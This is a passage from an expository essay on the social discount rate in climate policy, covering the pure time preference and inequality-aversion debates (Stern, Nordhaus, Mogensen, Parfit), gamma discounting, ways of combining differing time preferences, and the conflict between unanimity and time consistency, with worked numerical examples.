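Mogensen begins with the philosopher Simon Caney, who argues that a person's place in time is the wrong kind of feature to lower their moral status. Mogensen agrees, but doesn't think it follows that people must give every generation equal weight. A man may care more about his wife than about anyone else without thinking that other people have a lower status, because his reason comes from the relationship and applies only to him. If people have similar reasons to favour their children over their grandchildren, and their grandchildren over more remote descendants, they may give each generation less weight than the one before.

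The philosopher Paul Kelleher, whom Mogensen cites, argues that a social welfare function is not impartial by definition. Economists have kept the form of Ramsey's mathematics, he says, but not necessarily the utilitarian theory behind it. The weights in the formula can equally well express how much the present generation ought to care about its successors.

The philosopher Derek Parfit raised two objections to discounting on these grounds. He argued that concern based on kinship would not fall at a constant rate for ever, as the standard formula requires, and that special relationships do not justify inflicting grave harm on strangers. Mogensen rejects both objections. He replies to the second that relationships do seem to matter when we inflict harm. It may be permissible to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, but the reasons against doing so are much stronger if the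 one is your own child. He adds that large policies change who will be born. The people who suffer from today's emissions in a few centuries might not have existed under another policy, so it is hard to say that the emissions made them worse off.

Family ties also connect each of us to only some future people. A Canadian with no relatives in Bangladesh has no more reason to favour a Bangladeshi born in 2100 than one born in 2300. Mogensen answers that climate policy concerns humanity as a whole, and that everyone now alive may collectively have a reason to favour the generations closest to them.

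Even then, a positive δ is harder to justify than it first appears, because the number of ancestors a person has doubles with each generation back. Suppose that concern halves with each generation. A child has two parents who each give it half weight, a grandchild has four grandparents who each give it a quarter, and a great-grandchild has eight great-grandparents who each give it an eighth, so the total weight is always the same. A planner who adds up the concern that everyone now alive has for their descendants will therefore discount later generations only if concern falls by more than half with each generation.

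Parfit also worried about every generation reasoning this way. In a passage quoted in the online essay *Chasing Infinities*, he grants that we can plausibly favour people who already exist, even when others would gain more. But he warns that if each later generation does the same, the quality of life may keep falling until we and they together "wreck the Earth".

### Taking the rate from the market

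An important advantage of the market approach is that, with perfect markets, a planner could use the market rate for a small project without deciding whose values are right. Millner and Heal explain that an impatient person would borrow and a patient person would save, each until one more pound was no longer worth borrowing or saving at that rate. Both would then place the same value on an extra pound next year relative to a pound today. Their values would still differ, but they would agree about small changes.

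Supporters also appeal to opportunity cost, meaning what the money could earn elsewhere. In the Cato Institute's example, climate change will do $100 trillion of damage in a hundred years, and spending $10 trillion today would prevent it. Invested at 3%, the $10 trillion would grow to more than $190 trillion, enough to cover the damage and leave later generations a large surplus. At 2%, it would grow to only about $70 trillion, so preventing the damage would be better. On this argument, even someone who cares deeply about later generations should want the planner to use the market return.

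The first practical difficulty is choosing among many market returns. In 1972 the American government set a rate of 10% for public investment, based on what companies earned, and in 1992 it lowered this to 7%. In 2003 it told agencies to use 3%, the average return after inflation on ten-year government bonds over the previous thirty years. Bond returns later fell to about 2%. The flood barrier is worth $73 at 10%, $1,150 at 7% and $138,000 at 2%. More recently, Nordhaus and the Biden administration started from the same bond returns, but Nordhaus arrived at 4.5% and the administration at 2% because they adjusted for risk and uncertainty in different ways.

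Rates for the distant future are particularly hard to find because government bonds rarely last longer than thirty years. Some researchers have looked for them in the housing markets of Britain and Singapore, where buyers can own a home outright or lease it for a century or more. The difference in price shows how much people will pay today for the use of a home after the lease ends. Millner and Heal cite research that estimates the implied rate beyond a hundred years at about 2.6%, compared with an average return on property of about 6%.

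More fundamentally, people who aren't born yet can't buy or sell anything. Their parents may act partly on their behalf, but Millner and Heal show this isn't enough. Suppose parents give their children's welfare half the weight of their own. If the planner counts only the parents' preferences, the children get a weight of 0.5. If the planner also gives the children's own preferences a direct weight of 0.2, that rises to 0.7. A planner who gives every later generation some direct weight will always be more patient than the market. On the other side, the Cato Institute argues that poor people save little and have urgent needs, so market rates reflect their impatience too weakly.

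The opportunity-cost argument also works only if someone leaves $10 trillion invested for a century and then pays it to the people who suffer the damage. No existing institution can guarantee this, and any generation in between could spend the money. Arrow adds that the argument applies only to the extent that public spending displaces private investment, and taxes mostly reduce consumption.

Climate change creates a further problem, because market returns don't include the harm that emissions do to others. If a factory returns 5% to its owners and causes damage worth 2% of the investment each year, it returns only 3% to society. A carbon tax could correct this, but Millner and Heal show that today's prices don't contain enough information to set it. The right tax depends on how people value future damage, and the tax will change the returns investors earn. So a planner needs a view about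 δ and η before there is a suitable market rate to copy.

Finally, people's behaviour doesn't establish what is right. Saving decisions mostly concern the saver's own life, and they may rest on false beliefs. Millner and Heal cite research showing that farmland prices respond less to climate forecasts in American counties where fewer people believe in global warming.

According to *Philosophical Origins of the Social Rate of Discount in Cost Benefit Analysis*, economists had begun to rely less on opportunity cost and more on the philosophical claim that governments must respect citizens' time preferences. Philosophers, meanwhile, saw little moral value in those preferences, but hesitated to challenge opportunity cost because they thought it was a basic truth of economics.

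Opportunity cost still matters, even to a planner with a δ of zero. If vaccines or research would help the same later people more than a sea wall at the same price, the planner should choose those instead. Returns help to compare different ways of helping the future, but they don't determine how much the present should give up to help it.

### Stern against Nordhaus

Mogensen and the Cato Institute both put Nordhaus's δ at 1.5%, not 1%, which raises his discount rate from 5% to 5.5%. The two sides then look like this:

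| | δ | η | Growth | Discount rate | A million dollars in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | $249,000 |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | $4,700 |

The choice of η matters about as much as the choice of δ, though commentators often present this as a dispute about impartiality. Replacing only Stern's δ with Nordhaus's lowers the $249,000 to $63,000. Replacing only η lowers it to $70,000, and replacing only the growth forecast lowers it to $125,000.

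Nordhaus's first response to the Stern Review makes the same point with a climate-economy model. He began with an η of 1 and a δ of 3% that slowly declined, which together matched observed returns and savings. The model then recommended a carbon price of about $17 a ton. When he cut δ to 0.1% and left η alone, the price rose to $159. (The Review itself estimated $311. All these prices are for a ton of carbon, and the price for a ton of carbon dioxide is a little over a quarter as much.)

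Nordhaus then kept δ at 0.1% but raised η to 2.25 so that the model again matched observed returns, and the price fell back to about $20. A planner who counts every generation's welfare almost equally can therefore still reach Nordhaus's policy by caring more about inequality between generations.

This result also means that market data can't determine δ and η separately. If the market return is 5% and growth is 2%, a δ of 3% with an η of 1 fits the data, and so does a δ of zero with an η of 2.5. As with the British and French rates, the two pairs give different discount rates only when growth changes. If growth stopped, the first pair would give a rate of 3% and the second a rate of zero. The barrier would then be worth $52,000 to a planner using the first pair and the full $1 million to a planner using the second. Copying the market therefore gives a planner no guidance about futures in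 which growth stops, when climate damage might be hardest to bear.

Both sides also base their rates on average consumption, which hides inequality within each generation. The economist Thomas Schelling noted that some victims of climate change will be poorer than people in rich countries today. A taxpayer on $40,000 might, for example, pay to protect someone who will live on $20,000 a century from now. With δ = 0 and η = 2, a dollar is worth four times as much to the future person, so the planner should give the benefit extra weight. A planner who used the average growth rate would instead discount it by about 98%. Schelling drew a different conclusion, suggesting that governments might do more good by spending the money on reducing poverty now.

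Better climate models have not narrowed the disagreement. The Cato Institute's review used GIVE, one of the models behind the Biden administration's estimates, and varied only δ and η, from Stern's values to higher ones closer to those of Nordhaus and Dasgupta. The resulting social cost of carbon ranged from $39 to $279 per ton of carbon dioxide.

### The charge of paternalism

Nordhaus accused the Stern Review of "Government House utilitarianism", comparing its approach to that of colonial officials who impose their own moral theory on the people they govern. A planner who uses a market rate is open to a similar complaint, because they must choose which return to use and decide that the behaviour of today's savers should bind people who can't afford to save and people who don't exist yet. Millner and Heal conclude that, whatever its supporters say, the market approach is itself "highly normative".

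The best answer to the charge of paternalism is that a tax for the flood barrier protects other people. A government acts paternalistically when it overrides people's choices for their own good, for example by making them save for retirement. Even if citizens are free to neglect their own future, that freedom may not extend to other people's. If a planner must defer to the living whenever their choices affect the unborn, the unborn are subject to decisions they have no part in.

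A planner may have reason to depart from market rates even out of respect for people's own preferences. Millner and Heal describe an argument by the economists Andrew Caplin and John Leahy about people who care about their past as well as their future. Someone who decides at thirty how much to save may wish at seventy that they had saved more, but the market reflects only the choice made at thirty. Caplin and Leahy find plausible conditions under which market outcomes favour the earlier self as much as any efficient outcome can. A more patient planner would then be giving weight to what the same person wants later in life.

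These replies work well against people who are merely impatient or selfish, but less well against someone who has thought about the question and concluded that parents owe more to their children than to remote descendants. That is a moral view about how to treat others, and a planner who imposes a δ of zero overrules it. To justify this, the planner needs good reason to think the view is mistaken.

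Such reasons exist for high values of δ. It is hard to find any account of family ties or self-sacrifice that would support 6% a year, at which welfare a century away has almost no weight. The arguments are much less help in choosing between 0, the most common answer among economists who work on discounting, and 0.5%, their median answer. With η at 1 and growth at 2%, raising δ from 0 to 0.5% lowers the value of the flood barrier from $138,000 to $85,000.

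## Combining everyone's time preferences into one objective

A planner who can't establish whether δ should be 0 or 0.5% may prefer not to choose. The planner can instead give every view a weight and adopt the policy with the highest weighted total. If the first view ranks futures by a welfare function V₁, the second by V₂ and so on, each with its own δ and η, the planner maximises

W = w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + … + wₙVₙ

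where the weights w are positive and add up to one. The formula looks utilitarian, but Millner and Heal point out that V₁ measures how good a future is according to the first view, not how well off the people who hold that view will be. A pensioner without children who thinks δ should be zero still influences the planner's verdict on the year 2150.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The main argument for adding the views together comes from a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. It concerns choices among lotteries, which are options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. Harsanyi proved that if the individuals and the planner all rank lotteries by expected utility, and the planner respects the Pareto principle, then the planner's utility function must be a weighted sum of the individuals' functions. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis*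 (2024) proves a similar result by showing that if the planner's preferences are not a weighted average of the individuals' preferences, one can construct a decision in which the planner goes against every individual's preferences.

A planner who averages citizens' discount rates can reject a project that every citizen wants. Suppose one citizen has a δ of 1%, another has a δ of 5%, and the planner uses 3%. A project would add 65 units of welfare today, take away 100 in ten years and add 80 in a hundred years. The patient citizen values the loss at 90.5 units and the gains at 94.6, and so approves. The impatient citizen values the loss at 61.4 and the gains at 65.6, and also approves, almost entirely because of the gain today. But the planner values the loss at 74.4 and the gains at 69.2, and so rejects the project. A planner who added up the citizens' own valuations would approve any project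 that they all want.

The theorem doesn't determine the weights, and the weights mean nothing until the functions share a scale. Multiplying someone's utility function by ten leaves their choices among lotteries unchanged but increases their influence on the sum tenfold. When the functions measure people's welfare, the planner must judge whether a gain to one person is larger than a gain to another. This is difficult, but parents and doctors do it all the time. When the functions express moral views, it is harder to know what the comparison means. A planner would have to say how much value on the scale of someone with a δ of zero equals one unit on the scale of someone with a δ of 5%. Millner and Heal assume that the views share a scale, and acknowledge that this assumption is substantial.

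### Why the group's rate falls with the horizon

If people agree about everything except δ, adding up their welfare functions gives a single function in which welfare t years away has the weight

D(t) = w₁/(1 + δ₁)^t + w₂/(1 + δ₂)^t + …

The constant yearly rate that would produce the same weight is

δ(t) = D(t)^(−1/t) − 1

The citizen with a rate of 1% values welfare next year at 0.990 of welfare today, and the citizen with a rate of 5% values it at 0.952. With equal weights, the average is 0.971, which corresponds to a rate of 2.96%. For welfare in ten years, the figures are 0.905 and 0.614, with an average of 0.760 and a rate of 2.79%. For welfare in a hundred years, they are 0.370 and 0.008, with an average of 0.189 and a rate of 1.68%.

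The rate falls because the impatient citizen gives distant welfare so little weight that there is hardly anything to add. At a hundred years, 98% of the total comes from the patient citizen. The algebra shows where the rate ends up:

D(t) = 1.01^(−t) × [½ + ½ × (1.01/1.05)^t]

As t grows, the term in square brackets falls from one towards a half. The effect of this halving on the yearly rate shrinks as it is spread over more years, so the rate tends to 1%. At four hundred years it is 1.18%. By the same reasoning, the rate tends to the lowest δ in the group for any number of people and any positive weights.

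The weights still affect how quickly the group's rate approaches the patient citizen's. If the patient citizen had a weight of 1% instead of 50%, the group's rate would be 4.59% at a hundred years and 2.17% at four hundred. Even so, a very small minority would eventually determine the rate.

With η at 1 and growth at 2%, the flood barrier is worth about $52,000 to the patient citizen and $1,150 to the impatient one. The planner who adds up their views values it at the average of those two figures, about $26,600, while one who averages their rates values it at $7,600.

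Much the same happens when people disagree about η. Suppose two people agree on how much an extra pound is worth today (itself a choice of scale), but the first has an η of 1 and the second an η of 2. Once consumption has doubled, an extra pound is worth half as much as today to the first person and a quarter as much to the second. The planner's η is an average that weights each person by the value they place on the extra pound, so it starts at 1.5 and falls to 1.33 when consumption has doubled. After a century of 2% growth, it is 1.12. If consumption halves instead, an extra pound is worth twice as much as today to the first person and four times as much to the second, and the planner's η rises to 1.67.

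Millner and Heal combine the two results. With steady growth at a rate g, the planner's discount rate falls towards the lowest value of δ + η × g in the group. The person with the lowest δ may not have the lowest discount rate. At 2% growth, someone with δ = 0 and η = 4 has a rate of 8%, while someone with δ = 1% and η = 1 has a rate of 3%, so the second person has more influence over how the planner values distant benefits.

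### Gamma discounting

Weitzman, the economist who did most to popularise declining discount rates, began with uncertainty about facts. In *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, Weitzman (1998) considered a planner who doesn't know what return capital will earn in the distant future. A century from now, some unimagined technology may have made investment far more productive, or people may feel crowded, polluted and disappointed by slow progress. Weitzman gave each scenario a probability and calculated its discount factor, which is the value today of one future dollar. He argued that the planner should average these factors, not the rates, and proved that the resulting rate falls towards the lowest rate in any scenario as the horizon lengthens.

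In *Gamma Discounting* (2001), Weitzman applied the method to differences of opinion. He emailed economists with doctorates to ask what real interest rate governments should use for projects to limit climate change, and 2,160 replied. Chambers and Echenique report in *On Multiple Discount Rates* that the answers averaged 3.96%, with a standard deviation of 2.94 percentage points. Weitzman also asked fifty of the most distinguished economists, including many past and future Nobel laureates, to see whether they might agree with one another. Their answers varied about as much, with an average of 4.09% and a standard deviation of 3.07 points.

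The method takes its name from the gamma distribution, a lopsided curve that starts at zero and has a long tail of high values. The replies followed it closely. Averaging discount factors over this curve gives a simple formula, in which a dollar due in H years is worth

(β / (β + H))^α

today, where α and β describe the shape of the curve. Freeman and Groom (2014), in *Positively gamma discounting*, estimate α at 2.54 and β at 63.08. The rate is then 4.00% for one year, 3.29% for thirty years, 2.41% for a hundred and 1.27% for four hundred. The flood barrier is worth about $90,000, compared with about $20,000 at a constant 4%.

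Over still longer periods the rate falls to zero, because the curve includes rates arbitrarily close to zero. *Social Discounting and the Long Rate of Interest* (Brody and Hughston, 2018) gives a simpler example. If rates follow an exponential distribution with an average of L, a dollar due in t years is worth 1/(1 + L × t) today. With L at 4%, a dollar due in a century is worth 20 cents today, about ten times as much as at a constant 4%.

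The results for the very distant future depend on a few extreme answers. Freeman and Groom fitted their curve only to positive replies, but the survey's replies went as low as −3%. If a planner averaged the discount factors of all 2,160 economists, one reply of −3% alone would make a million dollars due in four hundred years worth more than $70 million today. A planner could reasonably exclude that reply, but would then have to explain why a reply of 0.1% should remain.

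Freeman and Groom's main criticism is that the economists may have been answering different questions. Some may have given the rate they thought just, and others a forecast of future interest rates. Weitzman encouraged quick answers and didn't ask how people had reached them. If the replies are moral views, asking more economists gives a better picture of the disagreement but doesn't reduce it. If they are forecasts of the same interest rate, the planner learns more about that rate from each additional forecast, and the combined rate hardly falls with the horizon. With moral views, the combined rate for four hundred years is 32% of the short-term rate. With forecasts, it would be 72% even if all 2,160 replies contained only as much information as twelve independent forecasts. Treating the replies as moral views rather than forecasts makes the social cost of carbon about three times as high.

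A planner should therefore separate the moral part of people's answers from the factual part before combining them. With the answers Drupp and colleagues collected, a planner could add up the respondents' values and use one pooled growth forecast.

In *Gamma discounters are short-termist*, Gollier objects to Weitzman's treatment of uncertain interest rates. He shows that no standard welfare function, which adds up discounted expected utility, supports it in general. His objection applies to averaging discount factors on money when future returns are unknown. It doesn't undermine adding up welfare functions with different values of δ, because there the planner averages the weights on welfare itself.

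### Dividing consumption among people who disagree

In the calculations so far, everyone judges the same path of consumption. If the planner can also decide who consumes what, people with different rates can trade, so that the impatient have more now and the patient have more later.

Gollier and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Aggregation of Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, studied a group that receives a given income each year, can't store it, and divides it efficiently, so nobody can gain unless someone else loses. They found that the group behaves like a single person whose δ is a weighted average of the members' rates. Each member's weight depends on how well they tolerate fluctuations in their consumption, and in the standard function this tolerance equals consumption divided by η. A patient person who insists on perfectly level consumption has no weight, because they will never agree to postpone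 any of it. As the years pass, patient members consume a larger share and their weights grow, so the group's rate falls. This depends on the usual assumption that people tolerate fluctuations better when they consume more. If people tolerated fluctuations less well as they consumed more, the group's rate would rise.

Heal and Millner (2013), in *Discounting under Disagreement*, extended this to a group that also decides how much to save, as joint owners of a fishery or a stock of capital do. They asked what preferences a single owner would need to make the same saving decisions as the group. Many different preferences meet this condition, but in all of them δ eventually approaches the lowest rate in the group. In the long run, the most patient member consumes everything. When the members' rates follow a gamma distribution and everyone has the same η, their formula implies that more disagreement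 raises the group's rate in the near future and lowers it later. With an average δ of 2% and an η of 2, the effect reverses after fifty years.

For the two citizens with rates of 1% and 5%, the three ways of combining their views give these results, with equal weights throughout:

| Method | 1 year | 10 years | 100 years | 400 years | Weight on welfare in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average the rates | 3.00% | 3.00% | 3.00% | 3.00% | 5% |
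| Average the discount factors | 2.96% | 2.79% | 1.68% | 1.18% | 19% |
| Divide consumption efficiently (η = 2) | 2.97% | 2.88% | 2.14% | 1.35% | 12% |

At η = 1, dividing consumption gives the same rates as averaging discount factors, and the patient citizen's share of consumption reaches 98% after a century. At η = 2, both citizens dislike uneven consumption more, so the patient citizen's share reaches only 87% and the rate falls more slowly.

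Averaging the rates also has a defence. Chambers, Echenique and Miller (2021) show in *Decreasing Impatience* that a planner must do this to stay consistent over time if the planner has to respect unanimous preferences only between single payments, such as $100 in ten years or $150 in twenty. (Strictly, they multiply the discount factors and take a root, which gives 2.98% here.) The project that both citizens wanted involves gains and losses at three dates, so a planner could turn it down and still respect unanimous preferences between single payments. Planners who instead average discount factors respect agreement about such projects, but they may later want to change their plans.

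Dividing consumption efficiently makes most sense for private goods. A flood barrier protects patient and impatient residents alike, so the planner can't give more of it to the impatient now and more to the patient later. The model also fits people who care about the future on moral grounds poorly. Someone who sets δ at zero out of concern for strangers born in 2200 isn't asking for a larger share of that year's consumption.

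### The choice of weights

Whether equal weights are neutral depends on how each citizen's function is scaled. In the two-citizen example, both functions are scaled so that welfare this year has a weight of one. If welfare rises by one unit every year for ever, the patient citizen values the increase at 101 units and the impatient one at 21. With equal weights, the patient view therefore contributes almost five times as much to the planner's total.

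Millner and Heal therefore suggest weights proportional to δ, so that each view contributes equally when welfare is constant. The patient citizen's weight falls to one sixth and the impatient citizen's rises to five sixths. The group's rate is then 4.31% at one year, 4.20% at ten years and 2.73% at a hundred. Welfare a century away counts for about 7% as much as welfare today, down from 19%, and the value of the flood barrier falls from $26,600 to about $9,600.

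These weights have a serious drawback, because someone with a δ of zero gets a weight of zero. A method that aims to treat all views equally would then ignore the most common view among economists who work on discounting. Someone with a δ of 0.1% would have a fiftieth of the weight of someone with a δ of 5%. However, if the future never ends, a δ of zero gives permanent changes infinite value, so any positive weight on that view would determine the answer to every question about them. Adding Stern's small yearly chance of extinction to everyone's rate would avoid both extremes, but the weights would then depend on how large that chance is.

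A market would produce another set of weights. Freeman and Groom describe a model by Jouini and colleagues in which experts trade with one another but disagree about discounting. Each expert's weight is proportional to their wealth multiplied by their δ. Two experts with rates of 1% and 5% would have equal weights only if the patient one started out five times as rich.

Dong, Tol and Wang (2025), in *The Weitzman premium on the social cost of carbon*, show how much these choices could matter for climate policy. They took the answers of 79,273 people in the Global Preference Survey, rescaled them to the economists' range of δ and η, and ran a climate-economy model separately for each person. The social cost of carbon was $5.40 per tonne of carbon when they used the average δ and η, but $30.50, or 5.6 times as much, when they averaged the costs calculated for each person. That second figure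 rose to $34 when they counted each country equally, $43.10 when they weighted countries by economic output, and $55.40 when they gave extra weight to poorer countries. Under other assumptions about climate damage, growth and preferences, averaging each person's cost gave a result 2.7 to 195 times as high as using the average δ and η.

The median figure was only about $7, and 77% of people were below the average. The average is so high because nobody's figure can fall below zero in these calculations, while a few very patient people have extremely high ones. Dong and colleagues find that the result would change little if views in general moved closer together, but a great deal if the most patient people moved towards the average. A carbon price of $30.50 would be higher than most people's own values support. The impatient majority's views still count in full when the planner considers what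 the policy costs today.

People can dispute any single set of weights, so a planner could consider a range of them. Chambers and Echenique set out conditions that lead to a rule of this kind. The planner rescales the views so that they all give the same value to a future with constant welfare. The planner then values each possible future using the weights in the range that give it the lowest value, and chooses the future with the highest resulting value. This rule is the ordinary weighted sum if the range contains only one set of weights. If the range contains every possible set, the planner judges each future by the view that rates it lowest.

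Suppose welfare will stay at 100 forever unless the planner acts, and the patient citizen's weight may lie anywhere between a quarter and three quarters. One policy would lower welfare to 90 for twenty years and raise it to 105 from then on. Its lowest value is 97.3, when the patient citizen has a weight of a quarter. This is below 100, so the planner rejects the policy. Another policy would use up natural resources, raising welfare to 110 for twenty years and lowering it to 95 afterwards. Its lowest value is 99.4, when the patient citizen has a weight of three quarters, so the planner rejects it too. With equal weights, the second policy would have a value of 101 and the planner would adopt it. The rule favours level welfare across generations, as Chambers and Echenique intended when they made a dislike of inequality between generations one of their conditions.

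The planner still has to decide how wide the range should be. Choosing the most pessimistic weights also doesn't always protect the future. If welfare is rising, the early years are the worst ones, and impatient citizens give those years the most weight. The planner must then give the patient citizen the lowest weight in the range. With 2% growth and an η of 1, the flood barrier would be worth about $4,450, less than half its value when the two rescaled views have equal weights.

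## Why respecting every view conflicts with consistency over time

When a planner adds up citizens' welfare functions, the group's discount rate falls with the horizon, so the planner may abandon a plan even though only the date has changed. Take the two citizens with rates of 1% and 5% again, with equal weights, and suppose the government could give up 100 units of welfare in year 50 to gain 125 units in year 60. In year-50 terms, the gain is worth 113.2 units to the patient citizen, who wants the exchange, and 76.7 to the impatient citizen, who doesn't. Both citizens keep these preferences over time, but the planner values the gain at 108.6 units today and approves the exchange, then values it at only 95.0 in year 50 and cancels it.

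The impatient citizen's influence on the decision grows as the exchange gets closer. Today, welfare in year 50 has a weight of 0.608 for the patient citizen and 0.087 for the impatient one, so the patient citizen accounts for about 87% of the total weight. In year 50, both give that year's welfare a weight of one, so their influence is equal. The planner supports the exchange through year 35 and opposes it from year 36 on. If the exchange needed long preparation, the government could spend decades preparing for it and then abandon it.

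### Stationarity, time consistency and time invariance

Let A and B be two possible futures, and let (x, A) be a future that begins with a year of consumption x and continues with A. V₀ is the planner's ranking this year and V₁ the planner's ranking next year. Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, distinguish three properties, which must hold for every x, A and B, and for any pair of successive years:

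- **Stationarity:** V₀(x, A) > V₀(x, B) exactly when V₀(A) > V₀(B). Putting the same year in front of both futures doesn't change how the planner ranks them today.
- **Time consistency:** V₀(x, A) > V₀(x, B) exactly when V₁(A) > V₁(B). If the planner prefers a plan today, the planner still prefers the rest of it next year.
- **Time invariance:** V₀(A) > V₀(B) exactly when V₁(A) > V₁(B). The planner ranks futures by the same rule whatever the date.

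The definitions contain only three inequalities, and each property links two of them, so any two properties link all three and imply the remaining property. The economist Yoram Halevy pointed this out in 2015 for a simpler setting with single payments.

Someone with a constant δ and an unchanging utility function has all three properties, but a person can have one without the others. Suppose someone would always rather have $100 today than $110 tomorrow, but would also rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30. This person applies the same rule every day, so their preferences are time invariant. But their preferences aren't stationary, and they aren't consistent over time either, because after 30 days the person will want to take the $100.

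The economist Tjalling Koopmans showed in 1960 that stationarity, together with some technical conditions, requires a single constant discount rate. The sum of the two citizens' welfare functions doesn't have one, so the planner who adds them up must also give up time consistency or time invariance. The planner in the example kept the weights equal at every date, which preserved time invariance but lost time consistency.

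### Jackson and Yariv's theorem

A planner might hope to avoid the problem by combining views in some way other than adding them up. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, a paper that appeared in a journal in 2015, proved that this doesn't help. They consider people who judge the same stream of consumption, each with a constant discount rate and a smooth utility function that rises with consumption. The planner's own function must also be smooth and must meet two further conditions:

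- If everyone prefers one stream to another, the planner does too.
- The planner's ranking is stationary, and it ignores any years in which two streams are identical.

Jackson and Yariv call the second condition time consistency because they assume the planner uses the same rule at every date. They prove that the planner's discount rate must then equal some member's rate. If no two members share a rate, the planner must also have that member's utility function, and so ignores everyone else. Economists call this dictatorship, although the chosen person needn't have any power. Under the theorem, the planner can still follow a different person when the group's views change, so always copying the member with the median rate would be allowed.

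The proof begins with Koopmans's result, which gives the planner a single constant discount rate. Suppose this rate differs from every member's. If the planner is more patient than every member, some delayed gain will appeal only to the planner. If the planner is less patient than every member, some delayed gain will appeal to everyone except the planner. The harder case is a planner in between, like the one who used 3% for citizens at 1% and 5% and rejected a project that both wanted. Jackson and Yariv show that such a project always exists, with gains early and late and a loss in the middle. Impatient members want it for the early gain and patient members for the late one, but the planner gives the late gain too little weight to make up for the loss.

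Respecting every view can conflict with consistency over time only when a project has costs or benefits on at least three dates. With only two dates, a planner can satisfy both conditions by averaging people's discount factors. But most public investments have costs and benefits in many different years.

Allowing the planner's discount rate to vary with the horizon doesn't restore consistency. Jackson and Yariv show that if everyone has the same utility function and the planner respects unanimous preferences, the planner must be maximizing a weighted sum of individual functions. Unless all the weight goes to people with the same discount rate, the planner will be present-biased, meaning more impatient about near-term choices than about distant ones. For instance, if people's discount factors are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the planner gives welfare t periods away a weight of 1/(1 + t). Economists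 often use this hyperbolic curve to describe people who keep putting off saving, but here it arises even though each person discounts at a constant rate and doesn't put saving off.

### Planners in the laboratory

In *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab* (2014), Jackson and Yariv tested whether people behave this way when they choose for others. Sixty participants at a Californian university each made 38 choices between two sets of payments to a group of three, and each choice could determine what another participant earned.

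The researchers wanted to control how patient the group members were, so they used coloured tokens in place of real delays. A blue token stood for a payment now, a red one for a payment one period later and a grey one for a payment two periods later. To a member with a discount factor of 0.9, the tokens were worth 1, 0.9 and 0.81 cents. Most participants saw only the resulting amounts in cents, but those who saw the tokens chose in much the same way.

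In one choice, two group members had discount factors of 0.2 and 0.9, and the third received 80 cents either way. The participant could give the group 105 blue tokens, the earlier payment, or 160 red tokens, the later one. The blue tokens were worth 105 cents to each of the two members, and the red tokens were worth 32 cents to the impatient member and 144 to the patient one. In the matching choice, both payments came one period later, which reduced these values to 21 and 95 cents for the earlier payment and 6 and 130 for the later one. Anyone who adds up the cents picks the earlier payment in the first choice and the later payment in the second. More than a third of participants chose this way.

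Over three such pairs of choices, 75% of participants were present-biased and only one of the sixty was consistent. People choosing at random would give matching answers in all three pairs about one time in eight, so carelessness is unlikely to explain why so few were consistent. Just under a third of participants behaved as if they cared only about the total, and the rest also gave some weight to equality.

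The experiment shows that people who try to be fair to patient and impatient members violate stationarity, but not that they would abandon their own plans. Millner and Heal point out that participants made each choice only once and never had to carry out a plan and then reconsider it. A proper test would give the group the first payment of the chosen plan, then ask the planner to choose again between what remained of the two options.

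### Letting the weights shift

Millner and Heal also show that a planner can respect several discount rates and remain consistent by giving up time invariance. The weights have to change over time according to a precise rule. If citizen i starts with weight wᵢ, then after t years that citizen's weight must be proportional to

wᵢ / (1 + δᵢ)^t

with all the weights rescaled so that they add up to one. The rule works because it keeps the relative weights that the planner gave each citizen's view of year t at the outset. In the example, the patient citizen's weight rises from 50% today to 87% in year 50. The planner then still values the 125 units at 108.6, and goes ahead.

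| Year in which the planner decides | Value of the 125 units with equal weights | Patient citizen's weight under the shifting rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 108.6 | 50% |
| 25 | 103.2 | 73% |
| 35 | 100.1 | 80% |
| 40 | 98.4 | 83% |
| 50 | 95.0 | 87% |

Under the shifting rule, the value is 108.6 in every row.

Millner and Heal use a story about twins, Ada and Bertha, to argue that it can be fair for impatient people to lose influence as time passes. The twins inherit a fortune, and a planner gives them equal shares. Ada is impatient and spends quickly, while Bertha saves. Ten years later, a planner who applied the same rule afresh would divide what was left equally, taking money from Bertha because she had saved more. Suppose each twin began with $1 million, and their holdings shrank at their discount rates of 5% and 1%. Ada would have about $614,000 left and Bertha $905,000, so the planner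 would take $146,000 from Bertha. Under the shifting rule, Ada has less influence over the remaining money because she has already spent more. After ten years, her weight is 40% and Bertha's is 60%, which matches their shares of what is left.

The shifting rule is mathematically the same as giving people fixed weights but counting all their welfare since the starting date, including what they have already had. It can also arise without anyone imposing it. In *On the time consistency of collective preferences*, Alcalá (2018) models people who own capital together and share its output efficiently, and finds that their weights follow this rule. Millner and Heal also cite some evidence from real households. In a 2014 study by Adams and colleagues, household spending clearly didn't fit a model with fixed weights and a single discount rate, but often fit one with shifting weights.

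The defence depends on the same people being present throughout, which won't be true over the century that a flood barrier lasts. Half the people alive in year 50 may be impatient, yet the shifting rule would give their view a weight of only 13%, even though they had no part in earlier spending. That weight would fall to 2% by year 100, so the planner would gradually approach the dictatorship that the rule was supposed to avoid.

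The planner's decision also depends on the starting date. Suppose a planner can give up 100 units this year for 125 units in ten years. A planner who started with equal weights fifty years ago would accept, but one who started with equal weights today would refuse, even with the same facts and citizens. In the story of the twins, the day of the inheritance is an obvious starting date, but a finance ministry has no such day. It would be strange if a new government could change the value of a sea wall by choosing a new starting date.

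Millner and Heal accept that time invariance is more plausible when different people decide at each date. They imagine a country that discovers oil and must decide in every period how much to extract. Some citizens care a lot about later generations and others care little. Each generation will probably strike its own compromise, since it has no reason to defer to what people thought long ago. Millner and Heal predict this behavior without claiming that it is good. A planner could instead add up the lifetime welfare of everyone who will ever live, using fixed weights for the generations. That planner would be consistent, but would have to ignore what living citizens think they owe to later generations.

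### Asking every generation

Feng and Ke (2018), in *Social Discounting and Intergenerational Pareto*, keep all three properties and change the Pareto principle. In Jackson and Yariv's theorem, the planner must agree whenever everyone in a single group agrees, but Feng and Ke require this only when everyone in every generation agrees. This requirement is much weaker, because later people rarely object to sacrifices that others have already made. Under it, a planner can have one constant discount rate and still give some weight to every person in every generation.

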